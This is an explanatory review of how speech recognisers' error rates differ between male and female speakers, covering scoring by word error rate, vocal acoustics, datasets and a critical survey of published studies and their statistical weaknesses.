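# Error gaps between male and female speakers in speech recognition, and whether converting spectrograms can close them

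## How speech recognisers are scored and how male and female voices differ

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software, called a recogniser, turns recorded speech into text for uses such as captions, dictation and voice control of phones and loudspeakers. Recognisers make more mistakes with some speakers than with others, and researchers have often compared their errors on men and women. The difference can be large when nearly all the training speech came from one sex. When the training speech came from both, the difference is usually smaller, and its size and even which sex has more errors vary from test to test. One proposed remedy changes the speech rather than the recogniser. A generative network, which is a neural network trained to produce new data that resembles its examples, converts a woman's recording so that it resembles a man's, or the reverse. The conversion works on a spectrogram,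 the picture of sound that most recognisers take as their input.

### From sound wave to text

Speech reaches a microphone as rapid changes in air pressure. A computer measures the pressure, usually 16,000 times a second for microphone recordings and 8,000 for telephone speech. *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction*, a chapter in a standard textbook, describes how a program turns these measurements into a spectrogram. The program cuts them into short overlapping slices, typically 25 milliseconds long, with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds. The sound hardly changes within a slice, so a calculation called the Fourier transform can split it into simple waves and give the energy at each frequency. Frequency is measured in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. The results for all the slices are then placed side by side to form the spectrogram, a grid with time along one axis, frequency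 along the other, and an amount of energy in each cell.

Most recognisers then reshape the frequency axis to match human hearing, which separates low tones better than high ones. The usual formula, m = 1127 × ln(1 + f/700), converts a frequency f in Hz to a value m in units called mels. The step from 100 to 200 Hz covers 133 mels, but the step from 3,000 to 3,100 Hz covers only 30, so low frequencies are represented in finer detail. Taking the logarithm of the energies makes the result less sensitive to how close the speaker's mouth is to the microphone.

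By the 1990s, the dominant design used separate parts to turn this grid into words. An acoustic model scored how well each slice fitted each speech sound, using hidden Markov models, which treat a word as a chain of sound states, and statistical descriptions of what each state sounds like. A pronunciation dictionary joined sounds into words, and a language model, a table of which words tend to follow which, helped choose between candidate sentences. Neural networks first took over part of the acoustic scoring. In later "end-to-end" systems, a single network maps the audio directly to its transcription (Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier, 2021, *Investigating the Impact of Gender Representation in ASR Training Data*).

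The simplest end-to-end design is connectionist temporal classification (CTC). An encoder, a network that turns the audio into a series of numerical vectors, outputs one character or a blank for every time step. A fixed rule merges repeated characters and then deletes the blanks. A blank between double letters keeps them from being merged. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of "dinner", which would come out as "diner" without blanks. Given the audio, each output is independent of the others, so a CTC system doesn't learn a language model.

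OpenAI's Whisper adds a decoder. Its encoder takes 30 seconds of sound at a time, split into 3,000 slices, and converts them into 1,500 vectors. The decoder then produces the text piece by piece, basing each piece on the encoded audio and the text so far. Training on 680,000 hours of transcribed speech also gave the decoder an implicit language model.

Newer recognisers use a decoder already trained on written text. In Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR, the encoder reduces a 128-band spectrogram to 12.5 vectors per second, and a small network called a projector passes them to a general-purpose language model, according to the *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026). The *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a larger related model in which a CTC component first drafts a rough transcript. The language model then writes the final text from the audio and the draft.

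*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) treats CTC systems, Whisper and recognisers built on language models as three generations, each relying more on knowledge of text than the last. This matters for male and female speech because the speaker's voice enters through the spectrogram. A decoder that relies heavily on likely wording can correct some sounds the encoder got wrong, but it can also replace an unusual phrase with a common one that the speaker didn't say.

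### Counting errors

The standard score is the word error rate (WER). A scoring program aligns the recogniser's output with a human transcript, the reference, in the way that needs the fewest corrections. It then counts the substituted, deleted and inserted words and divides the total by the number of words in the reference. The rate can exceed 100% because inserted words add errors without lengthening the reference.

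*A Multi-Discriminator CycleGAN for Unsupervised Non-Parallel Speech Domain Adaptation* (Hosseini-Asl, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of the errors a recogniser trained only on male speech can make on a woman's speech. She says "CIBA agreed to remedy the oversight" (Ciba is a company), and the recogniser outputs "SEVEN agreed to remedy the over site". "Seven" replaces "Ciba", "over" replaces "oversight", and "site" is an extra word, which makes three errors for six spoken words, a WER of 50%. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues then converted the woman's spectrogram towards male speech with a CycleGAN, a pair of generative networks that learn to convert between two collections without paired examples. The same recogniser then got "Ciba" right but still output "over site", leaving two errors and a WER of 33%.

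The remaining two errors arise because "oversight" and "over site" sound the same. Changing the voice could not distinguish them, because the right spelling depends on the rest of the sentence. The phoneme error rate (PER), which makes the same count on speech sounds instead of words, would count no errors here. The character error rate (CER) counts letters and spaces, and on the converted version it is four corrections in 35 characters, about 11%. The same transcript can therefore score 33% by WER, 11% by CER or 0% by PER, so comparing a PER from one experiment with a WER from another reveals little. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues report PER on one dataset, and CER and WER on a second.

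Evaluators usually standardise the text before scoring, which affects the WER. For instance, they may treat "I'm" and "I am" as equal and remove or standardise "um". WER also gives every word the same weight, so missing a company's name counts no more than missing "the".

The gender gap is the error rate on female speakers minus the error rate on male speakers, for one recogniser on one test set. It is negative when men fare worse. It can be stated in percentage points or relative to one of the two rates, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*, tested several recognisers on voice commands, among them a model trained on transcribed videos and a version of Whisper:

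| Recogniser | WER, women | WER, men | Gap in points | Gap relative to the men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on transcribed videos | 6.76% | 12.06% | −5.30 | −43.9% |
| Whisper large-v2 | 3.86% | 7.91% | −4.05 | −51.2% |

Whisper has a smaller gap than the video model in percentage points but a larger one in relative terms. This is because its error rate is lower for both groups, by about 43% for women and 34% for men. The relative gap also depends on which group's rate is used as the base. Dividing by the women's rate instead gives 78% for the video model and 105% for Whisper. Ginjala and colleagues avoid choosing a base by reporting the higher rate, here the men's, as a multiple of the lower, which gives 1.78 and 2.05. They also recommend publishing each group's error rate beside any such ratio, since the ratio can be near 1 even when both groups get unusable transcripts.

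### Pitch, harmonics and formants

A vowel begins at the vocal folds, which open and close as air passes between them. The rate of this vibration is the fundamental frequency, which listeners hear as pitch. The vibration also produces harmonics, weaker waves at whole multiples of that rate. A voice at 115 Hz has harmonics at 230, 345 and 460 Hz, and so on.

The throat and mouth then act as a filter, strengthening the harmonics near certain frequencies and damping the others. These resonances, called formants, appear as dark bands across a spectrogram. A speaker moves the formants by moving the tongue and lips, and vowels are distinguished mainly by the lowest two. *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction* gives example values for these two formants of 268 and 2,416 Hz for the vowel of "tea", and 903 and 1,695 Hz for the vowel of "cat".

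Men and women differ on average in both respects. Men's vocal folds are larger and so vibrate more slowly, and the size difference arises mostly at puberty. Among Americans in their twenties saying single words, the average fundamental frequency is 102 to 112 Hz in men and 200 to 212 Hz in women, depending on the vowel. By ages 40 to 60, women's averages have dropped to 165 to 178 Hz.

Longer vocal tracts have lower formants. In the vowel of "cat", the first formant averages about 650 Hz in young men and 865 Hz in young women, and the second about 1,720 and 2,027 Hz. The first formant is a third higher in the women but the second is only 18% higher, so no single stretching factor turns an average man's vowels into an average woman's. A recogniser trained only on one sex could also misidentify the other sex's vowels, because their formants lie at different frequencies from those in its training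 data.

These are averages, and the groups overlap. The amount of overlap depends on what people are doing when they are recorded. *Assessment of Two Audio-Recording Methods for Remote Collection of Vocal Biomarkers*, a study of the effects of smoking, reports means of 189 Hz for women and 123 Hz for men reading aloud, with standard deviations just under 30 Hz. In telephone interviews the means were 171 and 133 Hz and the standard deviations were larger, so a man one standard deviation above the male mean spoke at about 175 Hz, higher than the average woman. Non-binary speakers averaged 157 Hz when reading, with a standard deviation of 51 Hz. Formants also overlap, and can differ as much within the sexes as between them, according to LEDIR (2021), a linguistics site at the University of Toronto.

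Anatomy explains only part of the difference between male and female voices. Before puberty, boys and girls have vocal tracts of about the same size, yet boys already speak with lower formants. The gap in pitch between men and women is wider in Japanese than in Dutch. *Sexual Identity, Gender-Nonconformity, and Acoustic Speech Characteristics* links this to the greater value Japanese culture places on a pitch that matches the speaker's sex. Speakers can also change their voices on request. In *Spontaneous Voice Gender Imitation Abilities in Adult Speakers*, men asked to sound as masculine as possible lowered most of their formants, although the first did not change significantly.

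Voice quality also differs. *Phonetic differences between male and female speech* (2009) reviews findings that men use more creaky voice than women in two varieties of British English, and that women's voices are breathier in both British and American English. Both differences appear at first to be learned, though the review treats that as a question to examine. Learned and anatomical differences both affect the spectrogram, so the origin makes no difference to a recogniser. It does matter when converting one group's speech into the other's, because shifting pitch and formants by the amounts that anatomy predicts would leave the learned differences in place.

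### Gender labels and the main datasets

Speech datasets record little of this. They typically label each speaker with one of two genders, often chosen by the speaker. *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* (2026) lists two gender classes for each of the two voice-command datasets it uses. For one of them, Fair-Speech, Veliche and colleagues say they left out non-binary speakers because there were too few recordings to give reliable results. The exclusion is statistically reasonable, but it removes people whose voices may lie between the male and female averages.

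The label could also refer to either sex or gender. *Gendered speech development in early childhood* distinguishes the sex assigned to a child at birth from gender, a person's own sense of being male, female or neither exclusively, and argues that male and female speech differ far more than anatomy alone would predict. *Gender identity is indexed and perceived in speech* notes that gender identity also varies a good deal among men and among women. A two-way label doesn't record a speaker's pitch, vocal tract length or speaking habits. Garnerin and colleagues conclude that two speakers with the same label are not interchangeable in a dataset. A difference in error rates between labelled groups therefore shows which group got worse transcripts, but not which property of their voices was responsible.

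Five English-language datasets supply much of the evidence on the gender gap, or the whole of it in the case of some experiments.

Hosseini-Asl and colleagues used both TIMIT and the Wall Street Journal corpus (WSJ). TIMIT is a small collection of read sentences chosen to cover the sounds of English. It has 6,300 recordings totalling 5.4 hours, and about 70% of its speakers are male. WSJ has about 80 hours of people reading from the newspaper, divided equally between men and women.

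LibriSpeech contains over 1,000 hours of volunteers reading audiobooks, and both its training portion and its two main test sets are close to balanced between men and women. Women read 2,671 of the books in the training portion and men read 2,795. *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation* (2026) counts 20 men among the 40 speakers in "test-clean" and 16 among the 33 in "test-other". To divide the speakers, the makers of LibriSpeech ran an existing recogniser, trained on WSJ, on every speaker's recordings and put the speakers with fewer errors into the "clean" half. Testing only on that half leaves out the people whom the older recogniser transcribed worst, which could hide part of any gap between men and women.

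Common Voice is a crowd-sourced collection of volunteers' recordings of themselves reading prepared sentences. By early 2026 it contained 33,150 hours in 133 languages. Speakers can choose to report their own gender, so the male and female shares depend on who volunteers and who reports it. Users of the collection have to count these shares separately for each language and release.

Fair-Speech is a dataset from Meta intended only for testing. It has about 26,500 voice commands from 593 paid speakers in the United States, 321 women (54%) and 272 men. Veliche and colleagues, who built the dataset, say that they gave speakers broad prompts, such as how one would search for a song, and let them phrase the commands themselves. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) also describes the recordings as spoken, not read. Men and women in Fair-Speech may therefore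 differ in their choice of words as well as in their voices. Ginjala and colleagues infer that differences in error must come from acoustics or from the recogniser, but they base this on everyone having read the same sentences, which contradicts the builders' more trustworthy account.

### Who bears the errors

For many users, a wrong word is a nuisance they can quickly correct, but it matters more where speech is the only practical option. Jurafsky and Martin list captioning, legal dictation and aids for people whose disabilities make typing or hearing difficult. Someone who cannot type has no easy way to correct a bad transcript. A deaf viewer may not know that a caption is wrong, and in that case the error harms the viewer rather than the speaker.

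People in a group that gets poor results also come to believe that the designers did not have them in mind, according to *A Review of Speech-centric Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022). Garnerin and colleagues cite a 2011 news report on car navigation systems that worked less well for women. In it, an executive responsible for voice technology put the work of fixing this on drivers rather than the manufacturer, suggesting that many of the problems would go away if female drivers sat through lengthy training, and that women could learn to speak louder.

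Garnerin and colleagues are most concerned with broadcasting. Archives and search engines find radio and television material through its transcripts, and a passage with garbled names and key terms will not turn up in a search. If recognisers did systematically worse on women, recordings of women would be harder to find, and women would become less visible in public debate and in the historical record. The same argument would apply to men wherever men have the higher error rate, but women were already underrepresented in the French broadcast data that Garnerin and colleagues had studied earlier, making up only 35% of the speakers.

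## Tests of working systems: the size and direction of the gap

The most direct way to measure the gender gap is to run a finished recogniser on recordings of men and women and compare the two error rates. Researchers have done this for more than twenty years, on products such as YouTube's captions and on models that anyone can download. Their results differ on which sex has the higher error rate, though it is somewhat more often men. Most of the average gaps are only a few percentage points, but in one of the widest, from YouTube in 2017, women had the higher error rate.

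The same gap in percentage points also matters more today than it used to. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) puts the WER of the best recognisers at around 20 to 30% in 2005 and about 4.4% now. A gap of three points was modest in 2005, but it would nearly double one group's errors for a recogniser that gets 4% of words wrong.

### From telephone calls to YouTube captions

*Do speech recognizers prefer female speakers?* (Adda-Decker and Lamel, 2005) compared error rates for men and women on about 20 hours of speech. The recordings included prepared broadcast speech and spontaneous telephone speech in both American English and French, with 3 to 7 hours of each combination. Women had the lower word error rate in all four combinations, by 0.7 to 7%. It is unclear from the paper's summary whether these figures are percentage points or relative differences.

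They looked for the reason in how people talk. In 4,000 hours of training speech, they found that women kept closer to standard pronunciations than men did, while men repeated themselves more and had larger proportions of filled pauses such as "um". Both differences could lower accuracy for men. Recognisers of that period looked words up in a pronunciation dictionary, so a clipped or unusual pronunciation matched its entry badly, and a recogniser can mistake an "um" for a short word. But these findings don't show how much of the gap the differences cause. Measuring that would require comparing men and women who hesitate equally often and pronounce words equally carefully.

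The best-known result in the other direction concerns YouTube. Eticas Foundation's *Gender bias in Google’s speech recognition* describes an analysis from 2016 in which the linguist Rachael Tatman checked 1,500 words from 50 videos. The captions had 47% of the words right for the average woman and 60% for the average man. Tatman (2017), in *Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube’s Automatic Captions*, then used videos from the "accent tag challenge", in which people say where their way of speaking comes from. This let her separate gender from dialect. Jimenez and Kern (2026), in *Dialect and Gender Bias in YouTube's Spanish Captioning System*, reprint her error rates:

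| Dialect | WER, women | WER, men | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 38% | 30% | +8 |
| New England | 49% | 37% | +12 |
| Georgia (US) | 56% | 37% | +19 |
| New Zealand | 60% | 27% | +33 |
| Scotland | 52% | 55% | −3 |
| All five | 51% | 37% | +14 |

The average gap is 14 points, or 38% of the men's error rate. Much of it comes from New Zealand. Without New Zealand, the average error rates are about 49% for women and 40% for men, a gap of 9 points. In Scotland, men had a slightly higher error rate than women.

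Tatman and Kasten (2017), in *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy*, tested YouTube's captions again, along with Microsoft's Bing Speech, on four dialects of American English. Neither system's error rates differed reliably between men and women. YouTube's did differ by dialect and race, and were lowest for speakers of General American and for white speakers. YouTube's captions therefore had a large gender gap with one set of speakers and no reliable gap with another, so a single overall figure from either test would have been misleading.

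### Whisper and SeamlessM4T in 19 languages

In *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles*, Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) tested two multilingual recognisers, Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T, on 19 languages from eight language families. The recordings came from Common Voice and Fleurs, in which people read prepared sentences, and from VoxPopuli, which contains speeches from the European Parliament and covered 11 of the 19 languages.

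Attanasio and colleagues measured the gap relative to the men's error rate:

E = 100 × (women's error rate − men's error rate) / men's error rate

If women have a WER of 24% and men 20%, E is +20. Japanese and Yoruba were scored by character error rate instead, because word boundaries or spelling vary too much to count words fairly.

Such collections often have more men than women, and some people record far more than others, both of which can distort a comparison. Attanasio and colleagues therefore drew 1,000 random samples and averaged the error rates. Each sample contained 40% of the smaller group's recordings and an equal number from the larger group, and the mix of speakers was kept steady across samples. Fleurs doesn't identify its speakers, so they used software to represent the voice in each recording as a list of numbers, grouped recordings with similar numbers, and treated each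 group as one person.

On average, both models made fewer errors on women in Fleurs and VoxPopuli, but not in Common Voice. Common Voice also had the widest gaps, some against women and some against men. On Fleurs, SeamlessM4T's gaps were mostly between −10 and +11. The gaps were smaller on VoxPopuli, where the two models had similar values for Hungarian, Spanish, French, Dutch, Czech and German. When two separately built models have similar gaps on the same recordings, the cause is more likely to be the speakers or the recordings than a quirk of one model.

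The VoxPopuli result does not fit well with the explanation from 2005. If men fare worse because they hesitate more and pronounce words less carefully, the gap should be wider in spontaneous speech than in reading aloud, but the read collections had wider gaps than VoxPopuli. However, a speech in parliament differs greatly from a telephone call, and politicians may hesitate much less there than they do with friends.

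Attanasio and colleagues describe the gaps as statistically significant (p < 0.05), but their test does little to rule out chance. It appears to compare averages taken over the 1,000 samples, which all come from the same recordings. With enough samples, even a trivial difference would become significant. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of different speakers, which was small in some languages. The Yoruba part of Common Voice had 14 men and 20 women.

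van Zee, van Zee and Søgaard (2024), in *Group Fairness in Multilingual Speech Recognition Models*, give a better idea of how often a gap stands out from the noise. They ran 651 experiments with models of the Whisper family and of MMS, another multilingual family from Meta, on Common Voice and VoxPopuli. They found a significant gender gap in 29% of the combinations of language, dataset and model. Women fared worse in 11% and men in 17%. If there were no real gaps at all, about 5% would pass such a test by luck, so some of these gaps are real. The experiments reuse the same speakers, however, so they don't count as 651 separate pieces of evidence. In the remaining 71%, there was no significant difference between men and women.

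A relative gap can also be hard to translate into consequences for users. Attanasio and colleagues suggest comparing the share of each group's recordings that get a usable transcript. If a transcript with a WER above 20% is useless, Whisper on Fleurs would fail equal shares of men's and women's recordings in Dutch. In Arabic, it would fail 40% of the women's recordings and half of the men's. With a limit of about 40% WER, the difference in Arabic disappears. The size of the gap in practice therefore depends on what people want the transcript for.

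Common Voice also lets speakers choose the label "Other", which groups transgender, non-binary and other speakers together. Attanasio and colleagues compared these speakers with men in five languages. The "Other" group had more errors in seven of the ten combinations of model and language. SeamlessM4T's error rate was 53% higher for this group in Catalan and 39% higher in English, and Whisper's was 37% higher in German. But the two models often gave different results for the same speakers. Whisper had no gap in English and a gap of only 5% in Catalan. The samples ranged from 86 recordings in Spanish down to 8 in Catalan, few enough for one garbled transcript to shift the average noticeably. Attanasio and colleagues call this part exploratory. The results are a good reason to collect more recordings from these speakers, but there is too little data to estimate the size of their disadvantage.

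### The search for causes in the sound, the words and the model

To explain why women fare worse in one language and men in another, Attanasio and colleagues first measured average pitch, loudness and speaking rate. Men and women differed significantly on these measures in most datasets and languages, but the differences rarely correlated with the gap in errors. One of the occasional exceptions was a correlation of −0.83 between pitch and the gap for SeamlessM4T on VoxPopuli, which covers only 11 languages.

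Together, the acoustic measures explained an average of 24% of the variation in the size of the gap, and at most 42%. Some of this could be due to chance, since three measures with no connection to the gap would be expected to explain about 17% of the variation across 19 languages, and 30% across 11. The measures explained only 3% on average when used to predict the error rate of single sentences, which is a tougher test because there are many more data points.

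The words speakers used also explained little. Men and women sometimes said different things, even in the collections of read speech. Attanasio and colleagues counted names of people and places and parts of speech such as nouns and verbs, and measured the share of words that carry content. On average, these measures explained 9% of the variation in error rates, and none correlated significantly with the gender gap.

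Differences in formants or speaking habits could still explain the gap. Formants also differ between men and women, and average pitch does not measure them. Attanasio and colleagues also did not count filled pauses or non-standard pronunciations, the two habits that Adda-Decker and Lamel had linked to men's errors.

Next they examined Whisper's encoder, using the Common Voice recordings. For each position in time, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that guesses the speaker's gender label from the encoder's vector at that position. The probes were generally accurate. Their accuracy was highest at the very start of a recording, fell while the person was talking, and recovered towards the end.

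For each language, the researchers then averaged the probes' accuracy over the part with speech and compared it with the error rates. Accuracy was almost unrelated to the error rate of men (correlation 0.13) or women (−0.003), but its correlation with the gap between them was −0.65. In languages where the probes identified gender from the vectors more accurately, women's error rates were lower relative to men's.

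The correlation is striking, but it can't show that the readable gender information causes the gap, because something else could affect both. Common Voice has many more speakers in some languages than in others, and a probe trained on more voices is usually more accurate. Recording quality also varies by language, as does the amount of training speech Whisper had. A successful probe shows only that the vectors contain the information, and Whisper's decoder may not use it. With only 19 data points, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.85 to −0.28. A pattern across languages also may not hold across speakers of one language.

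A value of E below zero means that men make more errors than women, so a lower E is not always fairer. Attanasio and colleagues suggest that making gender harder to read from the vectors might reduce the gap. But if the correlation is causal, this would raise women's errors relative to men's, which would narrow the gap only in languages where men currently have more errors. Removing the gender information from a recogniser and testing it again would show whether the correlation is causal.

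### Gender gaps within dialects

Averages over a whole language can also hide gaps, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Van Zee and colleagues looked at 1,829 Spanish speakers in Common Voice who had given their gender, age and dialect. Whisper had no gender gap for Spanish as a whole, but it had gaps in almost all the dialects, except perhaps the Spanish of Spain.

Jimenez and Kern tested YouTube's Spanish captions, also by dialect, and found a much smaller gap. They used 2,147 sentences from 278 speakers in seven countries. The Mexican speakers were giving TEDx talks, and the others mostly read from a script. The WER was 20% for women and 21% for men, and gender alone had no significant effect. The character error rate was higher for women, at 9.5% compared with 8.5% for men. No country had a WER gap of more than 2 points.

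The one-point gap in women's favour may be due to the mix of speakers. All the Puerto Rican speakers were women, and Puerto Rico had the lowest error rate of any country, 16%. Averaging only the six countries with speakers of both sexes gives an error rate of about 21% for each sex. The loudness of the recording predicted errors far better than gender did. The gap is much smaller than the 14 points in Tatman's English test, but the two tests differ in language, speakers and year, so the comparison can't show that YouTube reduced the gap.

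For British and Irish English, Jimenez and Kern reprint results from a study by N. Markl of two commercial services, Google Speech-to-Text and Amazon Transcribe. The two services sometimes favoured different sexes in the same dialect. Excluding Leeds, where the printed error rate for women on Google's service is an implausible 90%, Amazon's service made more errors on women in seven of the eight remaining dialects. Its gap was widest in Belfast, with 56% for women and 34% for men. Google's service made more errors on women in only three of the eight, and in Belfast it did slightly better on women, with 19% against 21%. Both services clearly favoured women only in Dublin.

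In the United States, dialect and race have received the most attention. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial recognisers on more than 2,000 matched utterances. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) reports that Koenecke and colleagues found roughly twice the WER for speakers of African American English, and that they traced the difference mainly to the acoustic side because it was just as large when the phrases were identical. Attanasio and colleagues list the 2020 test among the studies in which recognisers did better on women in conversational speech. African American men are therefore in the higher-error group by both race and sex.

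Harris, Mgbahurike and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Gender and Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested whether the gender gap changes with dialect. They collected 13 hours of podcasts in Standard American English, African American Vernacular English, Chicano English and Spanglish, and had speakers of each dialect transcribe them. Recognisers generally did better on women, except in Standard American English, where they did better on men. This could help explain why results from English have been so inconsistent, since a test that uses mostly standard speakers would tend to find a disadvantage for women, while one that includes many speakers of other dialects could find the reverse. But 13 hours spread over four dialects and two sexes averages less than two hours per group, so a few unusual podcasters could affect the results.

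Mojarad and Tang found the most consistent disadvantage for men. They took 10,036 short stretches of speech from interviews with 113 men and 110 women who speak African American English, recorded between 1966 and 2019. They were mainly interested in two features of the dialect. Speakers may drop the last consonant of a cluster, saying "tes" for "test", or leave out "is" or "are", as in "She happy". The statistical models included gender and age as controls, so the gender results compare men and women after adjusting for age and the feature under study.

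The study tested five recognisers: two older systems with separate acoustic and language models, two versions of the CTC system wav2vec 2.0, and the smallest English version of Whisper. Overall error rates were high, from 28.5% for Whisper to 56.4% for the weaker of the two older systems. The recognisers did worse on men's speech than on women's in all 35 analyses (seven per recogniser), and the difference was significant in 23. In the analyses of word error rate, the men's rate was 1.6 to 7.2 points higher.

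The count of 35 out of 35 overstates the evidence, because the analyses share speakers and often the same recordings. The sets of speech that don't overlap provide 15 analyses of WER, and the gap was significant in ten of them. It was weakest in speech without the consonant clusters, where it was significant for only one of the five recognisers. The recordings may also confound the comparison. The largest batch, made in Washington in 1968 and 1969, has 40 men and 28 women, and the statistical models didn't control for when and where an interview took place. If the old tapes are harder to transcribe, they could account for part of the men's disadvantage. Still, five recognisers of three different designs all had the gap in the same direction, which is more agreement than most of these tests have produced.

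Men's overall disadvantage was much larger on Fair-Speech, where their error rates were about double women's. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* describes this difference as much higher than in comparable studies.

### Phoneme recognisers, noise and hospital interviews

A recogniser that outputs speech sounds instead of words has less chance to use the surrounding word to correct a misrecognised sound, so any difference in how hard male and female voices are to recognise might be clearer in its errors. Saha, Bao and Patwari (2026), in *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, tested two such systems, ZIPA and WhisperIPA, on four datasets: voice commands collected by the loudspeaker maker Sonos; video calls between people with various English accents (EdAcc); spontaneous speech in Shona, a language of southern Africa (WAXAL);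 and the collection of African American interviews that Mojarad and Tang also used (CORAAL). The gaps below are in percentage points of phoneme error rate (PER), and positive values mean that women had more errors.

| Dataset | ZIPA | WhisperIPA |
|---|---|---|
| Sonos voice commands | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| EdAcc | −1.7 | +2.8 |
| WAXAL (Shona) | +6.7 | −14.9 |
| CORAAL | −2.5 | +1.1 |

The gap runs in opposite directions for the two systems in all four datasets. Only ZIPA's gap of 6.7 points on Shona is significant. WhisperIPA's gap on the same recordings is more than twice as large in the other direction but isn't significant, which Saha and colleagues attribute to the small number of men (52). They repeated the analysis with a more lenient score that ignores swaps between similar sounds, and the results hardly changed.

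One weakness is that they scored the output against sounds that software generated from the written transcripts, so the reference is a standard pronunciation and not necessarily what the person said. A recogniser that accurately transcribes an unusual pronunciation loses points for it. If women do keep closer to standard pronunciations, this should have made men's results look worse. No such pattern appears, even on the African American interviews, where Mojarad and Tang found more word errors for men.

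Noise is another condition in which the voices themselves might matter more. *Evaluating Multichannel Speech Enhancement Algorithms at the Phoneme Scale Across Genders* (2025) compares WER for men and women at three levels of noise. Women had a significantly lower WER when the noise was about three times as powerful as the speech (p = 0.012) and, only just, when the two were equally powerful (p = 0.048). There was no significant difference when the speech was about three times as powerful as the noise. Only the result for the heaviest noise would remain significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. That result suggests that two tests of one recogniser could produce different gender gaps if one used studio recordings and the other used recordings from a busy street.

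Hospital interviews combine noise with spontaneous speech. In *ASR Under the Stethoscope*, Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2025) tested eight recognisers on 162 recordings of psychiatric interviews, made on mobile phones in the wards and consulting rooms of an Indian teaching hospital. The 110 patients and 7 doctors or therapists spoke Hindi, Kannada (a language of southern India) or Indian English. To compare male and female speakers, they mainly used a model from the Indian company Sarvam, the most accurate of the recognisers that give the time of each word.

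Across all three languages, the WER was 51.0% for men and 47.3% for women. It was also higher for men in Kannada (59.8% against 49.9%) and in English (47.3% against 44.4%). In Hindi it was higher for women (56.2% against 46.5%), and Kumar and colleagues say the Whisper-based recognisers also did worse on women's speech in that language. They report no significance test for gender alone.

These figures need more caution than that, because they are inconsistent. The rate for a whole group must lie between the rates for its parts, but the overall rate for men speaking Hindi is 46.5%, while male patients had 62.4% and male doctors 56.7%. Seven of the eight totals for men and women have this problem. Women speaking Hindi had lower error rates than men among both patients and doctors, but a higher one overall. There is a mistake in the calculation or in how the groups were formed, and until someone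 corrects it, the study can't show which sex fared worse. The difference between patients and doctors has firmer support. Patients had a median WER of 56.8% and doctors 50.5%, a highly significant difference, although it could partly reflect the voices of the seven doctors who took part.

### Direction and size by study

A minus sign means that men had the higher error rate.

| Study | Recogniser and speech | Who had more errors | Size of the gap |
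|---|---|---|---|
| Adda-Decker and Lamel | Recognisers of 2005; broadcast and telephone speech in English and French | Men | 0.7 to 7% |
| Tatman | YouTube captions; five English dialects | Women, except in Scotland | +14 points |
| Tatman and Kasten | Bing Speech and YouTube captions; four US dialects | Neither | No reliable difference |
| Attanasio and colleagues | Whisper and SeamlessM4T; 19 languages | Varies by language and dataset | Mostly −10% to +11% relative for SeamlessM4T on Fleurs; wider on Common Voice |
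| van Zee and colleagues | Whisper and MMS; many languages | Men somewhat more often | Significant in 29% of cases: 17% against men, 11% against women |
| Harris and colleagues | Several recognisers; podcasts in four US dialects | Men, except in Standard American English | Direction only |
| Jimenez and Kern | YouTube captions; Spanish from seven countries | Neither | −1 point, not significant |
| *Evaluating Multichannel Speech Enhancement Algorithms at the Phoneme Scale Across Genders* | Speech at three levels of noise | Men in heavy noise | Significant at the two noisier levels |
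| Kumar and colleagues | Sarvam; psychiatric interviews in three languages | Unclear, as the figures conflict | −3.7 points overall, no test for gender |
| Saha and colleagues | ZIPA and WhisperIPA; four datasets | No consistent direction | −14.9 to +6.7 points of PER; one of eight significant |
| Mojarad and Tang | Five recognisers; African American English | Men | −1.6 to −7.2 points; significant in 23 of 35 analyses |

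## Why the tests disagree: speaker mix, sample size and choice of measure

The same recogniser can have a large gender gap on one set of recordings and almost none on another. Ginjala and colleagues tested nine recognisers on English speech, using about 16,400 recordings from Common Voice and 26,470 from Fair-Speech. The nine were the CTC system wav2vec 2.0, three sizes of Whisper, and five systems built on pretrained language models. The same program standardised numbers, contractions and punctuation in all the transcripts before scoring. The table gives the WER for women and men, with the gap in percentage points.

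| Recogniser | Common Voice, women / men | Gap | Fair-Speech, women / men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 26.9% / 24.5% | +2.4 | 27.5% / 37.9% | −10.4 |
| Whisper small | 18.3% / 17.5% | +0.8 | 8.5% / 15.3% | −6.8 |
| Whisper medium | 13.7% / 13.0% | +0.7 | 7.4% / 10.5% | −3.1 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 11.1% / 11.1% | 0.0 | 6.8% / 9.0% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 11.0% / 10.6% | +0.4 | 3.6% / 8.8% | −5.2 |
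| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.0% / 8.0% | 0.0 | 3.1% / 6.8% | −3.7 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 8.6% / 7.7% | +0.9 | 4.6% / 9.1% | −4.5 |
| Granite-Speech-2B | 10.7% / 10.3% | +0.4 | 7.3% / 11.2% | −3.9 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 11.0% / 10.7% | +0.3 | 6.4% / 10.1% | −3.7 |

On Common Voice, error rates are the same for both sexes or slightly higher for women, but on Fair-Speech they are higher for men with every recogniser. For example, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B has an error rate of 8.0% for both sexes on Common Voice, but on Fair-Speech it makes more than twice as many errors on men as on women.

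Ginjala and colleagues suggest that an acoustic effect of the voices themselves shows up on Fair-Speech, where everyone supposedly read the same sentences, but is hidden on Common Voice by the variation in sentences.

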